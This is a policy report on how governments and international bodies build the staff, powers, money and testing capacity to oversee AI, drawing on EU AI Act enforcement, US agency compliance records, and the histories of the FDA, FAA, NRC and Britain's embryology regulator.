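# Building the capacity of governments and international organisations to oversee AI before it is widely deployed

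## What it takes for a government to oversee AI

Government oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means setting rules for the companies that build and use AI systems, checking whether those companies follow the rules, and stepping in when they do not. A parliament can create a duty with one vote, but a company can ignore it until a public body has the staff, equipment and authority to detect violations and act on them.

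The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, shows that rules can take effect before governments are ready to enforce them. Article 70, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Designation of national competent authorities and single points of contact*, requires each member state to give its national authorities adequate staff, money, technical resources and infrastructure. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance authorities, which check AI products and enforce most of the Act, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. In June 2026 the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu found it clear who the national authorities were in nine states, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six. When rules on labelling chatbots and manipulated images took effect two months later, Denmark still had no national supervisor and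 Danes had no domestic body to complain to, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* is more positive, reporting that every state met its duty to notify. Both accounts may be right, because a state can send Brussels a list of authorities before its parliament has passed the law that appoints them. Germany's appointing law was still a draft when the law firm wrote.

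### How far US agencies carried out their duties on AI

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) identified 45 separate duties in three binding US instruments: a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They searched public records in October and November 2022 for proof that each duty had been carried out, giving agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was ambiguous. They confirmed that 27 percent of the duties had been carried out. Agencies had failed to carry out another 16 percent by the deadline, and the public record was inconclusive for 58 percent.

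Some of the missed duties were about capacity. The 2020 Act required the government's personnel office to create a job category for AI specialists and to estimate how many each agency needed. The office had done neither by the time of the search, which was months after the deadlines.

Lawrence and colleagues then examined two duties that applied across government. The first required agencies with regulatory authority to publish plans stating which laws let them regulate AI, what information they collected from companies and what they intended to do. Only five of an estimated 41 agencies published one (the number is an estimate because the White House had never made public which agencies the duty covered). The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan, while the Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes and more than 30 collections of information. The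 Department of Transportation, which includes the aviation regulator, published no plan. The second duty was to publish an inventory of the agency's own AI uses. Between 47 and 78 percent of agencies had none, depending on which agencies are counted; the lower figure is for agencies already known to use AI. The border agency's face-matching system had its own public website but did not appear in its department's inventory.

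The researchers blame a shortage of expertise, leadership and staff, made worse by vague drafting. They also concede that agencies may have done work they never published, and may have discounted an order a president signed in his last weeks in office. The count also gives a trivial duty the same weight as an important one. Because the "unknown" share is large, the headline figure measures what an outsider could verify, which is less than what agencies did, so the missed deadlines are firmer evidence.

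Later checks found that more agencies were complying on paper, but with few resources. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that, under a newer set of duties, 30 of 35 large agencies had published the required compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI. The earlier plans had come from 12 percent of agencies, under a different requirement that covered a different group. Of the publicly named chief AI officers, 89 percent already held another senior post. About two-thirds of agencies asked Congress for no money specifically for AI. Those that did request AI money, excluding the Department of Defense, sought an average of $270,000 to run the officer's office.

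The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached a similar view. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that agencies had begun the work but had not met key requirements, and it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Agencies had carried out four of them by July 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also counted 94 government-wide AI requirements then in force. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that agencies had also missed three March deadlines in a presidential order aimed at state AI laws.

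### Using AI well is a different skill from overseeing it

Most of these American duties concern the government's own use of AI, so they are only indirect evidence about its ability to oversee companies. The main exception is the duty to plan for regulating AI, which had the worst results.

A government's capacity to manage its own use of AI is easy to confuse with its capacity to oversee the companies that build it, because both are described in terms of testing and risk. In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, told agencies to apply minimum safeguards to any "high-impact" AI they use, including testing before deployment and a way for people to appeal. The memo covers a veterans' hospital that uses AI to read scans, for example, but gives nobody the right to inspect the company that built the software. The number of AI uses reported at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110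 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), but using more AI does not by itself enable a government to examine models it has not bought.

The engineering skills a government needs to use AI also help it regulate AI. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes argue that regulators need in-house engineers both to update rules for AI and to use AI in processing permits and licences. Nay and Paredes work for Norm Ai, an AI company with an interest in the second use, but the case for hiring engineers does not depend on that use.

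Incentives carry over less well, because an agency that checks its own AI is judging itself. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that some agencies met the April 2026 deadline for OMB's safeguards and a few appear to have missed it. The Department of Energy relabelled two systems as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. The new label may have been correct, since one of the two was an office assistant, but no outside body had to agree to it. At the Pentagon, the office that leads the adoption of AI also oversees its responsible use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) describes workforce and collaboration problems there, and *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the oversight staff had filled three of ten authorised posts by February.

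### The parts of regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity is a public body's ability to understand, check and correct the activity it oversees, as distinct from its legal powers. Lodge and Mennicken (2017) point out in *Capacity in regulation* that regulators with similar legal powers have performed rather differently. They divide capacity into four abilities: to diagnose and forecast developments, to organise the regulatory process, to monitor and enforce, and to bring dispersed parties together. All four require money, information and enough skilled staff.

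For AI, it helps to divide the resources more finely into people, access to systems, test equipment, legal powers, money, independence and coordination. In an invented case, a grid operator wants to connect a new AI model to its control room, where the model would switch power lines without waiting for a human. The electricity regulator has twelve weeks to decide whether this is safe. The table shows what each resource contributes by removing one at a time and leaving the other six in place.

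| Missing part | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| People who understand both AI and the industry | The developer hands over 300 pages of test results. Nobody at the regulator can tell whether the tests cover the failures that cause blackouts. |
| Access to the system | The staff can try only the public chatbot. The control-room version has different tools and permissions. |
| Test equipment | The staff have the right model but no grid simulator and little computing power. They try forty faults by hand when they need forty thousand. |
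| Legal powers | The tests reveal a dangerous fault. The regulator can only advise, and the operator connects the model anyway. |
| Money | The first check goes well. The developer updates the model six weeks later, and the budget does not stretch to a second. |
| Independence | The staff recommend refusal. A minister who has announced the project overrules them. |
| Coordination | The cybersecurity agency already knows how to trick this model into harmful commands. It has no channel for telling the electricity regulator. |

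In each row, six of the seven parts are sound, but the public is no safer. Extra money therefore does the most good when it goes to the weakest part, which is often not the easiest to buy. For example, a second laboratory adds little if the regulator cannot access the model.

Legal design can make up for some shortages, so the case overstates the problem in one respect. If the law forbids the connection until the operator has proved it safe, a regulator with no simulator can still refuse it, and the operator must pay for the tests. The regulator still needs someone who can recognise a bad proof. Some shortages are also deliberate. Lodge and Mennicken note that a government worried about red tape may want its regulators to have limited capacity.

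Governments seem to establish offices and mandates before they acquire the technical means to oversee AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, with a focus on the most capable AI systems. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verifying compliance and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment relies on published documents, which tend to overstate the capacity of countries whose offices exist mainly on paper, so the true technical gap may well be wider.

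### The problem of timing

Every part of this capacity takes time to build, and it is hard to choose when to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows which of its effects will matter. By the time the effects are plain, industries, habits and other technologies have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of an early British commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. He did not expect forecasts to improve enough to remove the dilemma, so he recommended favouring decisions that are easy to reverse.

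The "pacing problem", a term that the American legal scholar Gary Marchant helped to establish, is that technology changes continuously while law changes in steps, each with its own drafting, consultation and litigation. A government may therefore understand a problem and still act too late. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that, in the two years to late 2024, the price of getting equally good answers from an AI model dropped to less than a 280th of what it had been. The EU took about as long, from August 2024 to August 2026, to get from the AI Act's entry into force to the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over the largest models, and it rescheduled several other obligations during that time.

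Capacity helps with both problems. Staff who test models before many people depend on them can discover harmful effects sooner, when changes are still easy to make. Having staff already in place also shortens the delay between a new rule and its first use. But capacity has a lead time, the interval between deciding to build it and being able to use it. A government that waits for clear evidence of harm before it starts hiring adds this lead time to the delay it already faces.

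The case against building capacity early is that a government may prepare for the wrong danger, as the motor car commission would have done if it had set up a department of road dust. This objection applies most to detailed rules and single-purpose equipment. It applies less to staff who can examine an unfamiliar system and to a legal right to access it, since both remain useful if the danger turns out to be different.

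### The main bodies

Several kinds of public body oversee AI. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act's other rules. Sector regulators, such as those for aviation, medicines, banking and energy, mostly predate modern AI and deal with its use in their own industries.

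The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests the most capable models and advises the British government. Its American counterpart is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and took its present name in autumn 2026. At the United Nations, an independent scientific panel assesses the evidence on AI, and governments discuss it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

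UK AISI and CAISI are evaluation institutes, which test AI models and advise government but usually have no power to compel anyone. A regulator can order a company to do something and penalise it for refusing. If an institute found a dangerous fault in a model a week before release, it could warn the developer, brief ministers and perhaps publish, but the developer would decide what to do. A regulator that found the same fault could forbid the release, if the law covered the case, but it would have to be ready to defend that order in court, which requires lawyers, formal procedure and a higher standard of evidence.

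An institute's lack of power has some advantages. A company has less to fear from showing an unfinished model to people who cannot fine it, and the institute can change its tests without amending a regulation. But the institute sees only what the company agrees to show, and the company can withdraw that agreement.

The AI Office has to do both jobs. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their makers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

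## How earlier technology regulators were built, before and after disasters

Older technologies provide the longest record of how regulators acquire staff, powers and equipment. In the United States, the regulators of medicines and aviation got their main powers after people died. The American nuclear regulator became a separate agency four years before its worst accident, and had to change again afterwards. Britain set up its human embryology regulator without a disaster prompting it.

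### Medicines in the United States

Before 1938, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had inspectors but little power over new drugs. In 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an effective treatment for bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze, and its laboratory had checked only the flavour, appearance and smell. The law did not require safety tests or ban the sale of toxic drugs (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). More than 100 people died, many of them children.

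Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the drug. They checked thousands of order slips, tracked down the company's 200 salesmen and, with help from local officials, recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons made. Legally, they relied on the technicality that the word "elixir" implied alcohol, which the product did not contain. Ballentine notes that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to recover it.

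A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to an FDA history of the 1938 Act. President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. The new law required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug, even if nobody had had time to read the application.

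The FDA had few people to review drug applications. When the pharmacologist Frances Kelsey joined in August 1960, it had twelve or thirteen medical reviewers, several of them half-time, according to her memoir, which the FDA published. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) gives a similar figure of seven full-time and four part-time staff. Pay was low, and reviewers often left to work for drug companies. In September, Kelsey's superiors gave her the application for thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe, because they expected it to be easy.

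Kelsey and two colleagues found problems with the application. The chemist, who read German, noticed mistakes in the translated documents. The pharmacologist questioned how well the body absorbed the drug. Kelsey thought the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. Each time the 60 days were about to run out, she told the American distributor, Merrell, that its application was incomplete.

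In early 1961 Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing thalidomide for the US Food and Drug Administration, read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in the drug's long-term users. She had earlier studied how drugs affect pregnant animals, and she asked Merrell, the company seeking approval, for evidence that thalidomide was safe throughout pregnancy. Merrell had none. Its representative complained to her superior, who supported her, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug after doctors linked it to missing and malformed limbs. Roughly 8,000 affected babies were born worldwide, 17 of them in the United States.

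It mattered that a reviewer was already in post, because the application arrived fourteen months before the link to birth defects became public. If the FDA had started recruiting only when the danger was clear, thalidomide would already have been on sale for about a year by then. Kelsey also had to recognise weak evidence without any proof of harm. She later wrote that her objections had been mostly theoretical and that the news from Germany surprised her.

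Luck also played a part. Kelsey suspected that Merrell had prepared its application carelessly because it expected quick approval, so a more careful company might have won approval. The drug still entered the country despite her refusal. According to WETA, Merrell gave 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, supposedly for research. The FDA thought that thirty or forty doctors had them.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 but had failed to win support for a stricter law. After the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress passed one within three months. Clarke explains in *50 Years Ago* that companies now had to prove a drug was effective as well as safe. They could no longer sell a drug until the FDA had approved it, and the agency had 180 days to decide. Rules issued in 1963 also required companies to send the FDA safety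 data before they tested a drug on people. Putting the law into practice took much longer, and in the 1980s the FDA was still finishing its review of whether the drugs it had approved before 1962 worked.

### Civil aviation in the United States

The aviation industry asked for regulation because its leaders thought flying would not succeed commercially until it was safer. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and running navigation aids, according to a history by the FAA, today's aviation regulator. After several crashes, including one that killed a senator, Congress set up an independent authority in 1938. President Roosevelt split it in two two years later. The Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), back under the Commerce Department, ran air traffic control, and a separate board wrote the safety rules and investigated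 accidents.

By the 1950s the equipment and staff of the US Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA) had fallen behind the growth in air traffic. *FAA's Silver Anniversary* (Milner and Garonzik, 1983) describes a modernisation plan from 1948 that the government adopted but never properly funded. In 1955 the CAA had no more staff than in 1947, although airline passenger traffic had doubled since 1949. Controllers calculated each aircraft's position from radio reports and could not locate it to within five miles. In January 1956 a study group appointed by President Eisenhower warned that the risk of mid-air collisions had become critical.

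Five months later, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. They were flying outside controlled airspace, where pilots had to see and avoid each other. A controller in Salt Lake City had received reports that both aircraft were at 21,000 feet and expected to cross the same line at the same minute, but the rules did not require him to warn the pilots, according to the FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*. Investigators concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time, and listed a shortage of air traffic control staff and facilities among the possible reasons.

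The government increased funding before it reorganised aviation oversight. The CAA's funds for airway facilities rose from $16 million to $75 million in a year, and its total budget reached $565 million two years after that, according to a chronology by the FAA (2022). In May 1957, Eisenhower's adviser Edward Curtis, who had started work before the collision, recommended a single independent agency. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower* reports that the administration planned to have a bill ready for January 1959. Two more collisions in the spring of 1958 killed 61 people, and Congress then passed a bill in three months.

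The Federal Aviation Agency, renamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1967, opened on 31 December 1958. It could write its own safety rules and control both civil and military use of the airspace. Nobody else in the executive branch could overrule its head on safety. It took over the staff and facilities of the Civil Aeronautics Administration and had 40,000 employees by January 1961, according to the FAA.

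These resources did not make flying safe at once. Eisenhower had warned Congress that the new traffic control systems would take time to make a decisive difference. In December 1960 two airliners collided over New York, again killing all 128 people aboard. The agency responded by requiring pilots to report faulty navigation equipment and by limiting speeds near airports.

### Nuclear power in the United States

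Nuclear power began as a government program. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, and a 1954 law allowed companies to develop commercial reactors for the first time, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*. The law made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from it. The AEC remained the main agency for civilian nuclear safety until 1975, according to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984).

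The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had plenty of experts, many of them in its own national laboratories, but it also wanted companies to build reactors, and strict safety rules could delay them or raise their cost. In the late 1960s electricity companies ordered reactors so quickly that the AEC's safety workload grew much faster than its regulatory staff. At public hearings that opened in 1972, engineers from the AEC's laboratories questioned its rules for emergency cooling, which is meant to stop a reactor core from melting when normal cooling fails. Critics argued that the agency could not fairly judge an industry it was promoting.

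Congress broke up the AEC without an accident forcing it to. The 1973 oil embargo persuaded the government that it needed one agency for all energy research, and this gave Congress an occasion to deal with the AEC's conflict of interest too. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 moved research and promotion to a new energy agency and made the AEC's regulatory staff into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

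The split removed a conflict of interest, but it did not make the NRC good at spotting danger. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier, and the operators there had made the same mistake before recovering. Neither the reactor's manufacturer nor the NRC had made sure that operators at other plants learned from the incident.

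A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that the NRC had paid too much attention to equipment and too little to the people operating it. The NRC then set stricter requirements for operators and created an office to study incidents across all plants. It also expanded its resident inspector programme, which it had authorised in 1977, so that at least two inspectors worked full-time at each plant. An inspector who is there every day can notice careless maintenance that staff might hide from an occasional visitor. Daily contact can also make inspectors too sympathetic to the plant, so the NRC limits how long they may stay at one site.

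The aviation regulator kept its two roles for much longer. The 1958 Act required it to both promote and regulate aviation. Lunken recounts in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* that critics called these aims incompatible after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996. That October, Congress removed the duty to promote aviation from the law. Unlike in 1974, it did not split the agency, so the same people now worked under a different instruction. The US government's AI testing centre raises the same problem because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry.

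### Human embryology in Britain

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. Britain then had no law specifically about creating human embryos in a laboratory. In July 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead a committee of inquiry into "recent and potential developments" and the safeguards they required, according to Hansard (1984), the record of parliamentary debates. These terms let the committee consider techniques that did not exist yet.

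The committee reported two years later. It recommended a licensing body with both executive and advisory powers (Cave 2023, *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*). It also proposed that researchers not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. People disagreed about whether 14 days was the right moral boundary, but an inspector could easily check compliance.

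Parliament took another six years to pass a law. In 1985 a bill that would have banned embryo research won a large majority in an early vote but ran out of time. That year, Britain's Medical Research Council and the professional body for obstetricians set up a voluntary licensing authority, which inspected clinics but had no legal power to close them. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act passed in 1990, and the authority it created opened in 1991. Since then, every clinic and laboratory that creates human embryos has needed a licence from the authority, and working without one is a crime.

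The authority has survived several proposals to abolish or merge it, according to Cave. The government announced a review of the law in 2004 because the science had advanced, and Parliament amended the Act in 2008.

Britain began regulating IVF early compared with the American cases, before any disaster had happened, but still thirteen years after the first IVF birth. It also had advantages that AI regulators lack. Only a small number of clinics offered IVF, and officials could find and visit each one. Many people objected to embryo research on moral grounds, which put some of the pressure on politicians that deaths had put on American politicians, even though nobody had been injured. Progress Educational Trust's *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority fit for purpose?* argues that the authority's primary purpose is to protect the embryo and that protecting patients comes second.

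### What the cases have in common

The American reforms look quick if one counts only from the event that set them off. Most of the preparation had happened earlier.

| Reform | Earlier preparation | What set it off | Time to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, 1938 | A bill before Congress for five years | Sulfanilamide deaths, autumn 1937 | 8 months to a new law |
| Medicines, 1962 | A Senate investigation since 1959 | Withdrawal of thalidomide in Germany, November 1961 | 11 months to a new law |
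| Aviation, 1958 | A modernisation plan from 1948 and the official warning of January 1956 | Grand Canyon collision, June 1956 | 30 months to a working agency |
| Nuclear power, 1975 | Years of criticism of the AEC's two roles | Oil embargo, October 1973 | 15 months to a working agency |
| Embryology, 1991 | Little | First IVF birth, July 1978 | 13 years to a working authority |

The disasters made politicians willing to pass reforms that others had already worked out. A government that wants to move quickly after an AI disaster would therefore benefit from having a bill and a staffing plan ready. However, it may pass whatever plan is available, including one that would not have prevented the disaster.

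Each of these bodies also built on an earlier one. The FAA took over the CAA, the NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff, and the British authority could learn from the voluntary authority that preceded it. An evaluation institute such as UK AISI could similarly provide the core of a future AI regulator, though its staff would have to learn enforcement.

All four regulators can also refuse to approve a drug, certify an aircraft, or license a reactor or a clinic, so applicants must make their case before they can proceed.

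### How far the comparison with AI holds

These histories favour the case for building regulators partly because researchers looking for lessons tend to study the FDA and the FAA, which still exist and which many other countries have copied. Less successful examples are just as relevant. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to restrict dangerous chemicals, but left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without a safety review. In 1991 a federal court overturned most of the agency's ban on asbestos, and Congress did not overhaul the law until 2016. The law had made each restriction so hard to justify that legal authority and an established agency were not enough.

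Regulation that is seen as a success can also do harm that is easy to miss. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug amendments had cut the number of new medicines by more than half while doing little to keep ineffective ones off the market. Other researchers replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also happened in other countries. The dispute is hard to settle because, unlike the victims of a bad drug, the patients who would have benefited from a drug that was never developed cannot be identified.

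Most published comparisons with AI focus on the FDA. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed in *Safe before sale* (2023) requiring developers of the most capable models to pass approval points during development and before release. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, emphasised the agency's control over market entry in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Companies produce safety evidence because they cannot sell without it. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider requiring approval for frontier models, but should pursue several other measures first.

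Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, argues with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier models. A drug is a defined substance with a stated use, but it is hard to say where an AI product begins and ends, because many companies may modify the same model and build it into their own products. Nobody can yet list all the ways a model might cause harm, let alone estimate how likely each is. Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval altogether, and they think governments could learn from lighter forms of regulation while testing methods improve.

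The speed of AI development makes the problem worse. Kelsey had more than a year to question Merrell about thalidomide, and the drug did not change in that time. An AI developer can change a model within weeks of releasing it, so a single approval would soon be out of date. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants may be a better precedent, because they watch a system while it is running.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the choice of comparison and instead compare AI with electricity and the internet, which spread gradually and had many uses. They argue that many risks depend on where and how people use a model, so checking the model before release would miss them. This is a good argument for giving sector regulators more capacity, but it is weaker for abilities that are dangerous in almost any setting, such as helping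 someone build a biological weapon. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected dozens of comparisons for AI in *AI is Like…* (2023) and warned that each one can steer policymakers towards particular solutions before they have examined the problem.

Another important difference is who has the expertise. The AEC employed many of the country's leading nuclear scientists, and the CAA ran the air traffic control system itself. Private companies employ most AI specialists and own the most capable models and the computers that run them. The FDA's position was closer to that of an AI regulator, since Merrell controlled most of the information about its drug. The law made up for this by requiring the company to hand over evidence.

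That solution depends on knowing what evidence to ask for, and the science of testing AI is still young. But drug testing was also poor when the FDA received its powers. Kelsey recalled being shocked by the quality of the studies that companies submitted in 1960. She partly credited the 1962 law for the improvement that followed, because it forced companies to run better trials.

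## The tasks of oversight and the staff they need

Frances Kelsey's job at the FDA was to read a drug company's evidence and decide whether it was good enough. A body that oversees frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, has to read companies' evidence too. It also has to produce its own evidence, keep up with a fast-changing technology and deal with accidents.

| Task | What the staff do | Skills they need |
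|---|---|---|
| Follow the technology | Work out what new models can do, how far behind foreign developers are and which risks are coming next | Machine-learning research, data analysis, intelligence analysis |
| Build tests | Turn a question such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon into exercises that evaluators can score | Machine-learning engineering, statistics, knowledge of the particular danger |
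| Run tests | Test important new models, including foreign ones, and check the results for errors | Software engineering, experiment design |
| Read safety documents | Decide whether a company's evidence supports its claims | Machine-learning research, risk assessment, law |
| Investigate incidents | Find out what happened, who was affected and whether the company has fixed the cause | Cybersecurity, computer forensics, interviewing, law |
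| Write standards | Agree on methods that companies and other governments can follow | Technical writing, negotiation, knowledge of the industry |
| Brief decision-makers | Explain findings to ministers and other agencies in time for them to act | Clear writing, experience of government, often a security clearance |

In the United States, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave most of these tasks to the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI and now CAISSI. Reading documents and investigating incidents make up more of the work of the EU's AI Office, which can demand answers from companies. It sent them its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and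 Anthropic how many safety incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, Uuk reports. Commission staff then have to judge whether the answers are adequate.

Even an existing test takes skilled people to run. A model's performance depends partly on its "scaffolding", the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Evaluators have to try several setups to find the model's best performance, and then read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning. For example, a model might fail 30 of 100 hacking exercises, and an engineer reading the records might find that a broken server caused ten of those failures. The model's true success rate would then be 70 out of 90 valid attempts, or 78 percent, and a minister who was told 70 percent would underestimate the danger.

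A regulator also needs lawyers and case managers. The AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It supervises general-purpose models, is responsible for codes of practice (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and enforces rules on some finished products, such as a chatbot whose maker built the underlying model.

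### What a fully staffed American centre would cost

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2026 what CAISI would need to carry out the Action Plan. Its researchers spoke to people at leading testing organisations and compared their results with staffing at similar bodies, including UK AISI. They estimated that an "equipped" centre could do everything in the plan for $84 million a year, while a "limited" centre could run basic tests and write baseline standards for $26 million.

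The institute first estimates the cost of one technical post at about $351,000. It takes a salary of $195,200, the top of the general federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone. The multiplier comes from the accounts of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI.

The institute divides the work into four workstreams. The cost of each divided by $351,000 is almost exactly a whole number of posts, so these sums seem to cover only staff. The remaining rows of the table apply the institute's percentages for support staff, overhead, contracts and computing.

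| Item | Cost per year | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5M | 10 |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6M | 70 |
| Monitor AI and run tests | $13.7M | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2M | 29 |
| Support staff, one for every 6 to 10 others | $5.3M–$8.8M | 15–25 |
| Other overhead, 10% of staff costs | $5.7M–$6.1M | – |
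| Contracts and grants, 10% of staff costs and overhead | $6.3M–$6.7M | – |
| Computing, 8% of staff costs and overhead | $5.0M–$5.3M | – |
| Total | $74.3M–$78.9M | 163–173 |

The result is $5 million to $10 million less than $84 million. The institute calls its support ratios approximate, and employing about 36 support staff instead of 15 to 25 would make up the difference. The equipped centre would then have 184 posts.

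The institute's report gives only a total for the limited centre, $26 million, so the staff numbers here are worked out from that total and cannot be used to check it. After computing, contracts and overhead, about $20 million is left for staff. That pays for 57 posts, around 50 of them technical or policy jobs. The centre could still test new models for the most serious risks, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks. It could do little work with the intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects or on rules for responding to AI incidents.

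Changing the cost of a post by 10 percent changes the total by $8.4 million, because the institute calculates nearly everything else as a percentage of staff costs. The institute may have counted some overhead twice by adding an extra 10 percent, or nearly $8 million, when the 1.8 multiplier already covers NIST's internal operations. It also acknowledges that a flat salary understates the cost of senior researchers and overstates the cost of administrators.

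The number of other staff could matter even more. The institute describes its support ratio as in line with UK AISI's, but according to Transformer, about 90 of UK AISI's roughly 250 staff were technical in August 2025, or nearly two other employees for each technical one. The two ratios are not quite comparable, because many of those other employees work on policy and strategy, which the institute includes in its workstreams. Still, if all 119 posts in the first three workstreams were technical and CAISI copied UK AISI's proportions, it would need about 330 people and $150 million a year at the institute's rates, although administrators' lower pay would reduce the cost somewhat.

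The institute bases its figure for computing on the number of staff, but the need depends on how many models they test and how thoroughly. Doubling that figure would add less than $6 million. If testing became ten times as expensive, the bill would rise by about $51 million with no extra staff.

The institute also expects the engineers who build tests to move on to other work after the first wave, because it thinks a good test can run for many years without a major update. This seems optimistic, because once every new model passes a test, the results no longer show which models are more dangerous. Rapid progress would therefore keep many of those 70 people building harder tests.

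### Actual budgets and headcounts

None of the three main bodies matches the equipped American centre exactly, but UK AISI comes close.

| Body | Annual budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66M in 2025/26, then £60M a year to 2029/30 | About 250 in August 2025; now more than 100 technical staff |
| CAISI | $10M, or about $15M with a temporary loan | About 33 posts, estimated from the larger budget |
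| AI Office, all units | €46.5M, as reported in 2025 | More than 140 |
| AI Office, safety and compliance units | Part of the above | 71 |
| AI Office, safety unit alone | Part of the above | 36 to just over 40 |

UK AISI's £66 million is worth about $89 million, or six times CAISI's budget even including the loan. The lower figure for later years comes from DSIT (2025), the institute's parent ministry, and is meant to "maintain current operations". DSIT describes its plans as a guide. If it keeps to them and prices rise by 2 percent a year, the institute's 2029/30 budget will buy about 16 percent less than its 2025/26 budget did, while the models it has to test become more capable.

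CAISI received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought the total to about $15 million a year. The estimate of 33 posts comes from dividing this by $456,000, the Institute for Progress's figure for the cost of one post, including overhead, contracts and computing.

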